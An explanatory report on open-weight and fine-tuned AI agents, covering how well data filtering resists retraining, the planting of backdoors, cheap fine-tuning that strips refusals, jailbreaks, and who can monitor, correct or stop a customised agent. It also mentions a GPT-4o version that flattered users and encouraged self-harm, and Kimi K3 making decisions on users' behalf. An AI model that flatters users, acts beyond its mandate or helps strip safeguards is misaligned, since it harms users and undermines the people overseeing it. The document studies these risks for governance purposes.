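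Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. As models grew, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered ones made only 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the improvement on other proteins. However, fine-tuning restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even in the largest model. This cost rose with model size, partly because each training step costs more in a larger model.

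In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER* by actively suppressing knowledge during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, removing the most medical fifth of a collection of web text and training models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text.

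They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
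| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The side effects were small for most subjects but larger for biology, which overlaps with medicine. The trend with model size is encouraging, but the results aren't fully comparable because suppression was gentler in the largest model.

The retraining also takes very little computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. One data-centre chip can do that in about 40 seconds. Without suppression, the retraining would take about two seconds.

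These times probably make both safeguards look weaker than they are, because a model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers without learning much medicine. The suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the merely filtered ones after the longest retraining Glarou and Jaggi tried. If suppression also made the $50 biology run 20 times as expensive, it would cost $1,000, but nobody has tested this.

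A related technique concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small group of weights during training, so the developer can delete those weights before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this produces two models from one training run, and that the developer could offer the complete one only to trusted users. The technique might suit companies that already sell one model and publish the weights of another.

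### An objection about how the weights are written

Two models can behave identically and still learn at different speeds. For example, suppose a toy model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and training should bring the product ab up to 1. The product starts at 0.01 whether a and b are both 0.1 or a is 1 and b is 0.01. But one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises it to only 0.012 in the first case, and to 0.109 in the second.

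Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) that differences of this kind could explain the results of *Deep Ignorance*. After they rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its behaviour, it could learn the retraining questions about as fast as the unfiltered model. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

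The experiments by Rosati and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the original resistance is simply an artifact of how the weights were written. They made only 293 updates, compared with about 10,000 in the original study, and ran each test three times. They also used a basic training algorithm, and other algorithms may give different results. The rewritten filtered model still did worse on questions outside its training set, at 54% against 60%, though its score varied by about five points between runs. Rewriting the weights also doesn't supply missing facts, so the retraining data would be just as hard to get.

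Their mathematical argument is more convincing. They construct a model that contains no information about a task but learns it in a single step. A developer therefore can't guarantee slow relearning just by showing that it removed the data, and has to test the finished model by retraining it. The example doesn't show that filtered models usually relearn quickly.

### What an agent can look up

Filtering training data is a weaker safeguard for an agent that can search the web, because the agent can find the missing information there. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models a passage containing the answer to each biology question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the passage, but none of the defences withstood every attack.

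At the time, Kyle O'Brien, one of the study's two lead authors, thought this mattered little because a person who could already search for dangerous information gained little from the models of 2025. In autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong that this view had been a mistake. O'Brien already knows how to program but gets enormous help from agents that run experiments around the clock, and an expert with harmful aims might benefit in the same way.

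O'Brien now worries that the study was too optimistic and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. A complete solution would also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material that someone gives it, and nobody knows how to build that into open weights. It's also unclear whether a very capable model could work out some of the facts that were filtered out from its knowledge of ordinary science.

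### Can dispositions last?

Filtering training data seems to work much less well for dispositions than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data without toxic and other harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data.

The likely reason is that a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so a developer can remove most of them. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to agree to help with a crime, and it can learn either behaviour from a few new examples. Some researchers also suspect that a model needs examples of bad behaviour in its training to learn to avoid it.

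The best evidence that dispositions can last comes from training that isn't meant to remove them. In Plaut's experiments, agents kept 84% of their gains in careful behaviour when they were later trained to be more helpful. A retailer that fine-tunes an agent doesn't want it to become careless, so a disposition that survives ordinary fine-tuning would be valuable to the retailer even if an attacker could easily remove it.

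### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

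Moonshot met its stated aim on this test, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash (85.7%), while the uncut model scored above it. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Readers of headlines such as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) could easily think the new model was worse at hacking than the old one.

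The effect was probably small partly because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Casper and colleagues list hacking and cyber defence as an example of abilities that filtering may not be able to separate. The timing of the cuts may matter too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. The cuts therefore probably applied only to that later training, and anything K3 learned about hacking in pretraining would still be in the weights. If so, the tamper resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is weak evidence about K3.1 Pro.

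A December 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on simulated computer networks suggests that the released model is still very capable. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. UK AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, so the cuts don't seem to have lengthened the lag.

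Refusals offered little protection in the previous model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 together with the British institute and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how dangerous the model could become if its safeguards failed. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned versions were less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level in the company's risk framework.

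OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached that level. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

For an open-weight model, this kind of test is more informative than checking whether the original version refuses. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

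But the result depends on the training methods and data of 2025, and people will still have copies of gpt-oss when better methods and data arrive. The comparison with existing models can also miss a gradual increase in danger, because every new release can pass if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

The gpt-oss research also complicates the case for filtering. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one way of filtering the data ineffective in gpt-oss, while other studies found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. Different filtering methods may explain the different results, but model cards often omit how much data developers removed.

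### Traits that persist by accident

Some of the original developer's influence may last because nobody thinks to remove it. Political censorship is a plausible example. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese, at a rate similar to DeepSeek R1-0528's, but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company that builds on the model and tests it only in English might never notice the censorship.

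CAISI tested the original model, so its findings don't show how much censorship carries over to derivatives. If the model learned about an event in training but refuses to discuss it, a fine-tuner can probably remove the refusal with little training, at least in the languages the new training covers. A one-sided account learned in pretraining would be harder to correct, because the fine-tuner would have to supply the missing facts.

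A closed developer's safeguards might also limit what a competitor's model can do. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than expected from its general scores. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so training data collected from Claude would contain few good answers to them, and a model distilled from Claude would be weaker at hacking as a result.

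This explanation is speculative, since Moonshot has not confirmed that it distilled Claude. Even if it is right, the gap didn't last. K3.1 Pro came out about three months later and solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks, despite the cuts.

A more serious possibility is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many hands, and that anyone along the way could add one. Ordinary fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place, because the new data are unlikely to contain the trigger. A fine-tuner who doesn't know the trigger would also have trouble finding the backdoor by testing.

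Traces of a model's origin can also survive fine-tuning. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A developer can also add a watermark to the weights, though it is difficult to make one both durable and hard to notice. Methods that compare weights could help Alibaba recognise a published derivative of Qwen, but a retailer couldn't use them to find out which model Fin's agent came from, because Fin keeps its weights private.

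## Who can set, check, correct or stop a customised agent?

The deployer can usually stop an agent quickly, because it controls the tools the agent uses. Finding out why the agent went wrong and fixing it is harder, and who can do that depends mainly on who holds the weights. A company that runs a fine-tuned open-weight model on its own machines has the most control, but must also do all the maintenance.

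### An agent that pays the wrong refunds

Suppose the shoe retailer allows refunds within 30 days. Its agent handles 400 refund requests a day, and one Monday it starts wrongly approving 12 a day, at an average of $80 each. The mistake costs the retailer $960 a day until someone notices.

Whoever notices the bad refunds will probably work for the retailer. Shoppers who get money they weren't owed have little reason to complain, and a developer or host that can read the conversations is unlikely to check them for late shoe returns. If staff read 50 of the day's 400 conversations, chosen at random, they have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one bad refund. Reading 100 raises the chance to 97%.

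Staff can switch off an agent's refund tool or send every refund to an employee for approval. This takes minutes and doesn't require access to the weights. Finding the cause of the problem takes longer, because there are several possibilities. Someone may have worded the policy badly, the model may have changed, the agent may have learned the behaviour from its fine-tuning data, or a host may have changed how it runs the model.

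With a closed model rented through an API, the retailer can reword the policy, go back to an earlier version if the developer still offers one, or try a different model. If the fault is in the weights, only the developer can correct it, and it won't prioritise one retailer's refunds.

If the retailer fine-tuned the closed model on the developer's service, the training data is another possible cause. The retailer may have used conversations from last January, when staff were accepting late returns of holiday gifts. It can remove those examples and train again, as long as the developer still allows new training.

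If the retailer uses an open-weight model on a host's servers, it can rerun the failed conversations on a second host's copy of the same model. If that copy refuses the late refunds, the first host's set-up is the likely cause, and the retailer can change hosts without changing models.

On its own machines, the retailer can replay the failures with the exact weights that produced them, compare the fine-tuned model with its base, and retrain it. Nobody else can do this for the retailer, so the extra control helps little unless its staff have the skills to use it.

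| | Closed model through an API | Closed model fine-tuned on its developer's service | Open-weight model run by a host | Fine-tuned open-weight model on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Sets the weights and usage rules, can monitor use, updates the model, can close the account | The same, and can screen the training data | Set the original weights and the licence, but can't see, correct or stop the agent | The same as with a host |
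| Host | Usually the original developer | Usually the original developer | Sets the model's precision and any filters, can monitor use, corrects its own set-up, can end the service | The deployer |
| Deployer | Sets the prompt, tools and refund limit, reads transcripts, rewords the policy or changes model, can switch the agent off | The same, and can set habits through training examples | The same as with an API, and can move the same weights to another host | Can set, check, correct and stop everything, including the weights |

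The shopper has the same limited powers in all four arrangements. They can choose how to word the request, compare the decision with the published policy, ask to speak to a person, or shop elsewhere.

### What a developer can do while it runs the model

Google's service is an example of provider-run fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of examples, ideally at least 100 to 500, and chooses a Gemini model and the number of passes through the data. Google then trains the model, keeps the weights on its own machines, and gives the customer an address to send requests to.

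A developer in this position can screen the examples before training, but screening misses a lot. Wang and colleagues weakened models' refusals with examples that a safety filter had passed. Testing the finished model should work better, because it can reveal damage whatever the cause. But the developer can test only for general problems, such as help with crime, because it doesn't know what each customer's agent is supposed to do.

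By default, Google also saves copies of the model during training and gives each its own address. A customer could therefore use early stopping, which Schreiber and Goldstein tested as a remedy for emergent misalignment, without holding the weights.

A developer that runs the model can also monitor its use. Anthropic keeps customers' Claude Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Mozilla lists zero data retention as a feature that closed suppliers usually include, but a company that chose a closed supplier for that reason may not get it with every model.

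When a developer hosts the model, one update can correct every customer's agent. In April 2025, outside testers found that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but couldn't recall existing copies.

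Closing an account stops a customer immediately, but a determined customer can open another under a false name. Anthropic, for example, has complained of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Which closed models can businesses still fine-tune?

OpenAI is ending fine-tuning, at least on its self-serve platform. Since July 2, it has refused new training jobs even to existing customers that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

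Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, instead extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers in February 2026. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote on Microsoft's blog that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of these models. Microsoft also offers reinforcement learning on GPT-5, in which the model practises using the customer's tools.

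Google had extended fine-tuning to Gemini 3.5 Flash by June, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). Anthropic offers much less, and the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024.

| Original developer | Models open to fine-tuning | Main limits |
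|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older GPT models on its own service; GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 through Microsoft | No new customers on OpenAI's service; Microsoft's GPT-4o extension is for current customers |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 2.5 Pro and Flash, as of June 2026 | Google Cloud may retire 3.5 Flash from May 19, 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | A 2024 model, available for training in one Amazon region |
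| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite and several earlier Nova models | Nova 2 Lite is available for training in one region |

None of these is its developer's best current model. One plausible reason is that newer models follow long instructions well enough that fewer customers need fine-tuning. Developers may also not want to host and check thousands of fine-tuned copies of their best models.

Cloud companies are making it easier to fine-tune open-weight models. In February, Amazon added reinforcement learning for gpt-oss and Qwen models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). A business that wants to retrain a recent, capable model will therefore often have to start from open weights. If it can't download its fine-tuned Qwen, it will be tied to one host almost as firmly as it would be with a fine-tuned Gemini, so it should check this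 before paying for training.

### What a licence can demand

Once the weights are public, the licence is the original developer's main remaining tool. According to Alderson, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.6" prominently. Mistral has also set various conditions on commercial use, while DeepSeek's terms have become more permissive.

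The K2.6 clause gives Moonshot publicity but no control over how an agent behaves. It could still help customers, because the visible name would let them see which base model they depend on, something Fin refused to disclose. But most companies that sell agents fall below the threshold of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year.

Other licences do forbid particular uses, but the developer has to discover a breach before it can act, and it can't see what a model does on a company's private servers. It can more easily check a label on a famous product, which may be why Moonshot's clause applies only to very large users.

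### Is the host running the right model?

A retailer that rents an open-weight model also has to trust the host to run it properly. The host can compress the weights more heavily to save money, or worsen the model's performance by accident, for example by formatting tool instructions incorrectly. The model would then make more mistakes with refunds, even though it would have the same name and might still write fluent replies.

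The retailer can check the host's copy by running the published weights on a rented server and giving both copies the same test conversations. Suppose the reference copy uses the refund tool correctly 98% of the time and the host's copy 95%. With 200 conversations each, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.8 points, so a 3-point gap isn't convincing. With 1,000 each, it typically produces about 0.8 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck.

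Some hosts also report the probability of each token. Comparing these probabilities can reveal a change before it causes visible mistakes. They needn't match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. The test conversations should look like ordinary traffic, since a dishonest host could send obvious tests to a better copy.

The original developer also has a reason to run such tests, because bad hosts hurt its reputation. But under a permissive licence, it can do little more than publish the results. With a closed model, customers have no reference copy, so they can compare today's answers with last month's but can't show that the model is the one the developer tested.

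### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

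Anthropic and the Trump administration disagree about the reason for the export controls. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, and argued that it revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

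Customers lost access to the models for 19 days, regardless of their contracts and prompts. The practical damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order against a model that companies had built on for a year would do much more harm.

Fable 5 also returned with a change. According to RANE (2026), it would now fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A customer that resumed with the same prompt and model name could therefore get different behaviour and would need to test its agent again.

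A similar standoff could happen again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that in October the government still hadn't published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

A company running its own copy of an open-weight model would have been safe from an order of this kind, because it needs no supplier to keep the model running. The law could still require it to stop using the model. In July, White House officials discussed a ban on Chinese models that would have applied to the companies using them, but Washington decided against it. Under such a ban, existing copies of the Chinese model Kimi would still have worked, but a bank using one would have had to switch it off.

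### What the deployer gains from customising

A deployer with its own copy of the weights can keep an agent unchanged for as long as it likes, which matters if the agent took months to test. Closed developers also offer fixed versions, but only for a limited time. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 will have been available for 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down.

OpenAI gave only three months' notice of GPT-4.1's retirement, half of what it normally promises. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 are in the worst position, because an adapter made for one model's weights doesn't work with another's. They can keep their training examples and tests, but they need another model that they're allowed to train.

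One Gemini customer reported this problem in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's developer forum. The customer's production service was built on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on June 17, 2026. At the time, Google allowed no fine-tuning of any Gemini 3 model. It later allowed fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Flash is a smaller model than Pro.

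Another advantage of open weights is that customers can keep their data private. A hospital that trains and runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to a supplier. Xu and colleagues report that, in July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights also let customers keep control of the knowledge they build up. A company that fine-tunes a model through a closed developer's service gives up part of this advantage because it has to upload its best examples.

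Fine-tuning can also teach an agent things that it would otherwise have to look up. C3 AI, a business software company, has a data-description system that doesn't appear in public training data. When a model could only retrieve the documentation, it passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. Giving leading models agents and tools raised that to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes, according to Lorica (2026) in *What I learned from companies training their own models*.

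### Do fine-tuned agents follow the rules better?

These examples are about skill, but a retailer also needs to know whether a fine-tuned agent follows its refund policy better than one that has the policy in its prompt. Vendors' success stories rarely include that comparison. In Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, a telecommunications customer reports 73% more positive feedback on its agents' responses after fine-tuning. That figure doesn't measure whether the agents followed policy, since an agent that approved every refund would also get positive feedback.

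In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned agents completed more of their ordinary tasks but also more harmful ones. Thomson Reuters had a milder version of this problem when its first, fairly simple fine-tuning improved its models on the target tasks but made them worse at other things. The company now starts from a strong open-weight model, continues the pretraining on its own data, and then trains it further in several stages, which few retailers could afford to do.

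Reinforcement learning is a more direct way to teach a rule, because the deployer can write the rule into the grader. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which customers supply the grader. A retailer's grader could score any refund granted after day 30 as zero. But if it scored only customer satisfaction, training would reward the agent for being too generous.

A fair test would give the same policy to a prompted agent and a fine-tuned one, count violations on requests that neither had seen, then change the refund limit from 30 days to 45 and count again. The prompted agent needs only a new sentence in its prompt, but the fine-tuned agent may have learned the old limit so well that it ignores the new one. Until someone shows otherwise, it seems sensible to fine-tune for lasting habits, such as asking for an order number, and to keep changeable rules in the prompt.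 Hard limits belong in the refund tool, where the model can't override them.

### The burden of running it

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers who add AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models* reports that more of them used open models than closed ones, but only 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

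The 12-point difference understates the success of open models, because more developers try them. Multiplying each adoption rate by its production rate suggests that about 40% of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one.

Model quality doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Only 17% of respondents named poor performance as a challenge with open models, while 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and updates, 23% deployment and scaling, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Mozilla also found that developers who had given up on open models mentioned cost and compliance about as often as those still using them, but complained more about operating the models.

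Company size made a large difference only for closed models.

| Share of users with the model in production | Small businesses | Large enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 54% | 73% |
| Open models | 53% | 57% |

SlashData attributes the problem to a lack of tools for hosting and upgrading open models, not a lack of money or expertise, since large companies have both. That's plausible, but large companies may also have stricter security reviews, which would offset some of their advantages. Some developers who used both kinds of model may also have used the open ones only for experiments and never planned to put them into production.

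The survey shows that open models are harder to put into use than closed ones, but not how much of the difficulty comes from customising them. The published results don't separate fine-tuned models from unmodified ones, or rented models from those that companies run themselves. Fine-tuning services remove some of the work. Before these services existed, a company needed its own chips and an infrastructure team, as Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes.

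Maintenance is harder to delegate. Suppose Moonshot fixes Kimi K3's tendency to make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. A customer of Moonshot's own service could get the fix without doing anything. A company with a fine-tuned copy would have to download the new weights, repeat its fine-tuning and retest everything. The training might cost only a few dollars, but testing takes staff time, and leading developers release new models every few months. If the company skips the update, it keeps the old fault. Its fine-tuning may also have weakened the original safety training, which nobody outside the company will notice.

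Open weights don't let a deployer check everything. The Open Source Initiative warns that users may be unable to fully audit or secure a model without the training data and code.

The extra control is therefore most valuable to a company with engineers who can use it and a strong need for it, such as confidential data or an agent that must not change unexpectedly. A small retailer is often better off with a rented model, strict limits in its refund tool and a backup supplier.

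### When users can retrain the agent too

The freedom that lets a deployer escape the original developer's control can also let users escape the deployer's control, depending on what users gain by altering the model.

A shopper who downloads the retailer's base model and trains it to approve every refund gains nothing directly, because the altered copy has no access to the retailer's payment system and the retailer's own agent hasn't changed. A fraudster could still use a downloaded copy to practise, trying thousands of stories until one works and then telling that story to the real agent. Practice would be less useful if the retailer had fine-tuned its model privately, because the copy and the real agent would behave differently.

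Users can escape a deployer's control over a model's answers when the weights are on their own device. Suppose a school trains a small tutoring model not to write pupils' essays and installs it on their laptops. A pupil who can copy the model file can retrain or replace the model. The school could have each laptop check that the file is unaltered before running it, but that works only on machines the school manages. The school could keep control of the tutor by running it on its own server, though pupils could still use another model at home.

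Employees are a more serious case, because they may already have the permissions that an agent needs. If a bank gives its programmers a coding agent that asks for confirmation before it deletes anything, a programmer who finds this annoying could use their own login to run a copy retrained not to ask. The bank's systems would treat the copy's actions as the programmer's. To keep control, the bank would have to limit what the login can do, require a second person to approve dangerous actions, and log what happens. These measures work whichever model the programmer uses.

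### Does an easy exit weaken a closed developer's rules?

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* that open weights give customers a "credible right to exit", which limits what closed developers can charge and which uses they can forbid. Ramakrishnan, who runs an AI insurance firm, adds that the right is credible only if a company knows how long switching would take and how much performance it would lose. The best measure is the number of weeks its engineers would need to switch.

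A customer should leave over a rule only if the rule costs more than leaving. Let r be the monthly cost of obeying the rule, q the monthly loss from using a weaker model, s the monthly saving on tokens, M the one-off cost of moving, and T the number of months over which the customer plans. Leaving pays if

r > M/T + q − s.

Suppose a move takes 12 weeks of an engineer's time at $5,000 a week, so M is $60,000. The open-weight model saves $5,000 a month but causes $8,000 a month in extra mistakes, and the company plans a year ahead. Leaving saves money only if the rule costs the company more than $8,000 a month. If the company has kept its prompts and tests easy to move, so that the switch takes three weeks, the threshold falls to $4,250 a month. A closed developer can therefore impose small burdens on nearly all customers and large ones on those who would find it hard to leave.

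The software around the model also affects how easily customers can switch. Ramakrishnan reports that in May an independent agent framework using Anthropic's model beat Anthropic's own Claude Code by 21.8 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Eight weeks later, only about three points separated the top entries. If the best agent software comes from closed developers and works best with their models, customers who rely on it will find it harder to leave, however good open-weight models are.

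Some evidence, such as OpenAI's 80% price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, suggests that competition limits prices. There is less sign that it limits the rules developers set. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5 even though this harmed its relations with customers, and OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to newcomers. Good open-weight models were available at the time of both decisions. Lisk's estimates also suggest that few customers switch between open and closed models when prices change. This evidence does not prove that customers' ability to leave has no effect on rules, because nobody can observe the rules that developers considered and dropped.

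The clearest sign of a softer retirement policy is that Microsoft, a rival host of closed models, advertised its longer support for fine-tuned GPT-4o as something customers could get nowhere else. A customer that only wants a later retirement date may therefore not need open weights.

Michael Aaron Cody makes a related argument about governments in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy in Focus, 2026). He says the order against Fable 5 was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be true, but the episode is weak evidence about open weights, because the order ended after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards and the comparable model Anthropic had named, GPT-5.5, is also closed.

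Users' ability to switch models probably matters most for rules that protect other people. Anthropic's ban on cyberattacks gives a retailer little reason to abandon Claude, but it gives a criminal a strong one, and the criminal can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Anthropic can still enforce the ban on its own service, but that only stops attacks that require a more capable model than the open-weight ones available.

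## Who answers for a fine-tuned agent in law, and what do openness rules change?

In the European Union, a company that fine-tunes a model almost never takes over the original developer's legal duties for that model. It may still be legally responsible for the product it builds and for harm the product causes. The United States has no comparable federal law. In the summer of 2026, its government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models but did not ban them.

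### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats a general-purpose model separately from the systems companies build with it. The model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and first offers it in the EU under their own name, even free of charge. When a developer uploads weights to Hugging Face, the provider is therefore the developer rather than Hugging Face.

Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm on a large scale.

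Suppose a software firm fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models and sells the resulting agent to a shoe retailer.

| Company | Legal role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Provider of the model | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
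| Software firm | Provider of the AI system | Make sure shoppers know they are talking to an AI. Many more duties if the use is high-risk |
| Retailer | Deployer | Few for a refund agent. For a high-risk use, follow the provider's instructions, have trained staff oversee the system and keep its logs |

High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether someone can repay a loan. A refund agent would not normally be one.

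A developer outside the EU can also clearly exclude the EU market when it releases a model. If the software firm builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider and would have to document training it never saw.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

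Suppose the software firm trains an eight-billion-parameter model on 30 million tokens of support conversations, which costs about $13 at Thinking Machines Lab's prices. Suppose also that the developer pretrained the model on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5. At about six operations per parameter per token:

- the original training took 6 × 8 billion × 18 trillion, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations
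- the threshold is a third of that, or 2.9 × 10²³
- the fine-tuning took 6 × 8 billion × 30 million, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸.

The firm would need 200,000 times as much training to reach the threshold, which would cost about $2.6 million at the same price per token. The ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because size appears in both calculations. Even a company that continues a model's pretraining on its own documents would need about six trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

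A fine-tuner often doesn't know how much computing the original developer used. If it can't estimate the amount, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. In the example, the second threshold is still 23,000 times the computing the firm used.

A fine-tuner that changes a model enough to become a provider has to document only its own changes and training data, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, it takes on all the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes becoming a provider through fine-tuning as exceptional.

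It is less clear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it on the developer's own service. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor. A company that fine-tunes Gemini through Google never holds the weights, so Google may count as having modified the model.

The threshold is easy to check, which matters when there are more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20. Someone who removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk and publishes the result would normally stay far below the threshold, even though the new version may be much more dangerous.

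The Commission could still argue that such a person had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only an indicator. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller ones, which it could do by running a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

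### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because published weights reveal little about either.

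The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. This standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's, which also requires the training code.

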